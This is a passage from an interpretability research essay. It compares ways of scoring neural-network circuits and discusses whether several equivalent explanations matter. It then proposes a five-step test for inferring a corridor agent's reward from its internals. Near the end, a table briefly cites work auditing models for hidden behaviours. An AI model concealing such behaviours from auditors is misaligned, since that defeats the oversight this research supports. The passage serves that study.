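| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

With zeros, the score did little better than chance. With resampling, it did much better, and its mistakes were small. Some of them may be due to chance, since one percentage point is a single prompt out of 100. Errors were larger when Geng and colleagues made the candidates themselves by swapping parts of known circuits. In a task about comparing years, using zeros led to the wrong choice in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) similarly reports a case in which zeros and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

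To test whether context distortion explained the wrong choices, Geng and colleagues took 100 that persisted on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the better score on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This supports context distortion as a cause, though they acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself. They also point out that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses, so even a score that always agreed with behaviour wouldn't identify the mechanism.

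### When several explanations are harmless

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Likewise, if all the surviving explanations of a network predict its behaviour and let people control it, perhaps it doesn't matter which one they use.

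Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity about a reward as harmless if every remaining candidate gives the same result for the purpose at hand. The same test applies to interpretability findings. Two explanations that perfectly predict every tested intervention can disagree only about untested inputs or interventions, so the ambiguity matters to someone who wants to use the explanation in those cases.

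The evidence on how much surviving circuits differ is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some must produce almost the same output, and a small difference in output doesn't change the answer if the preferred answer is well ahead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that implement identical functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the circuits compared in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found alternative circuits more often when the model was unsure of its answer.

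Whether the ambiguity is harmless also depends on the purpose. Any of several equivalent circuits is enough to predict an answer. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting one circuit has to know about the others, because they may keep producing it. Explanations used to infer a reward can differ in every neuron as long as they all imply the same reward. If one explanation of the corridor agent includes a prize and another a penalty per move, which one we accept affects what we should expect the agent to do at a side door.

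### A test for a claim about an agent's reward

The five steps below combine the requirements that emerge from these studies, but they are not an established protocol. The example is a corridor agent that plans, makes no mistakes and always walks straight out.

The researcher first names two rewards that the available behaviour can't separate. In this example, they are the reward of 1 for leaving and the penalty of 1 for every move.

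Next, the researcher states which internal finding would favour one of them, and on what assumptions. Suppose the network computes a number for each place it could move to and tends to choose places with higher numbers. The number is 0.45 for room A, 0.5 for room B and 0 beyond the exit. If these numbers are proportional to the expected return, the ratio of A to B should be 0.9 under the prize and 1.9 under the cost, whatever the units. The observed ratio is 0.9, so the finding favours the prize.

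This depends on the assumption that a reading of zero means no further reward. If training never required the network to produce a meaningful number for a finished episode, the 0 beyond the exit might be arbitrary. The readings for the two rooms would then fit the cost equally well, with about 0.56 as the reading that means no further reward. A probe could be trained to match either reward, so the researcher must also choose the number by its effect on the agent's moves.

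In the third step, the researcher intervenes by overwriting the number for room B with 0 while the agent is in room A. The agent should now stay, because room A has the higher number. If it still goes, it doesn't use this number to choose, and the claim fails. If it stays, the result is consistent with the claim, but also with the alternative, a cost with a shifted zero. Staying and going have the same immediate reward under both accounts, so under both the agent should choose the room with the higher number. For comparison, the researcher changes other activations by a similar amount. The researcher also repeats the test in new corridors to check that the map works outside the ones where it was fitted.

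Then the researcher predicts what the agent will do in an environment that wasn't used in the search. If room A gains a side door without a prize, the prize-seeking agent should ignore it, while the agent that loses 1 per move should take it. But an agent might also ignore the door because it doesn't recognise it as a way out. The agent's choice alone wouldn't show whether this is the reason, but it becomes less likely if the network's number for the door is the same as for the exit.

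Finally, a behavioural tester gets as many runs and as much computing time as the researcher used, including on signals that led nowhere. In this example, behavioural testing is clearly better, because adding the side door separates the two rewards in one run, and putting a prize behind it in another shows whether the agent recognises the door. Reading the network would be worthwhile only if such tests were expensive or impossible, if the agent could detect them, or if there were many more candidates. With 32 possible rewards, a tester whose experiments each halve the list needs five experiments, so reading the network would save four if it narrowed the list to two.

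Published studies have carried out the steps separately.

| Step | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Name rewards that behaviour leaves open | Langosco and colleagues: the coin, the wall or moving right | They knew the candidates from the design of the training levels |
| Find internal evidence for one | Langosco and colleagues: the critic's values pointed to the wall | The critic didn't guide the agent's moves |
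| Intervene and check the change | Mini and colleagues in mazes; Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues in Sokoban | The edits changed destinations and plans, not how much the agent valued an outcome |
| Predict behaviour in a new environment | Taufeeque and colleagues: a much larger Sokoban board | The prediction was about planning |
| Compare with behavioural methods on the same budget | Sheshadri and colleagues, with AuditBench | The targets were hidden behaviours, not rewards that lead to the same behaviour |

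None of these studies took a single claim about an agent's reward through all five steps.
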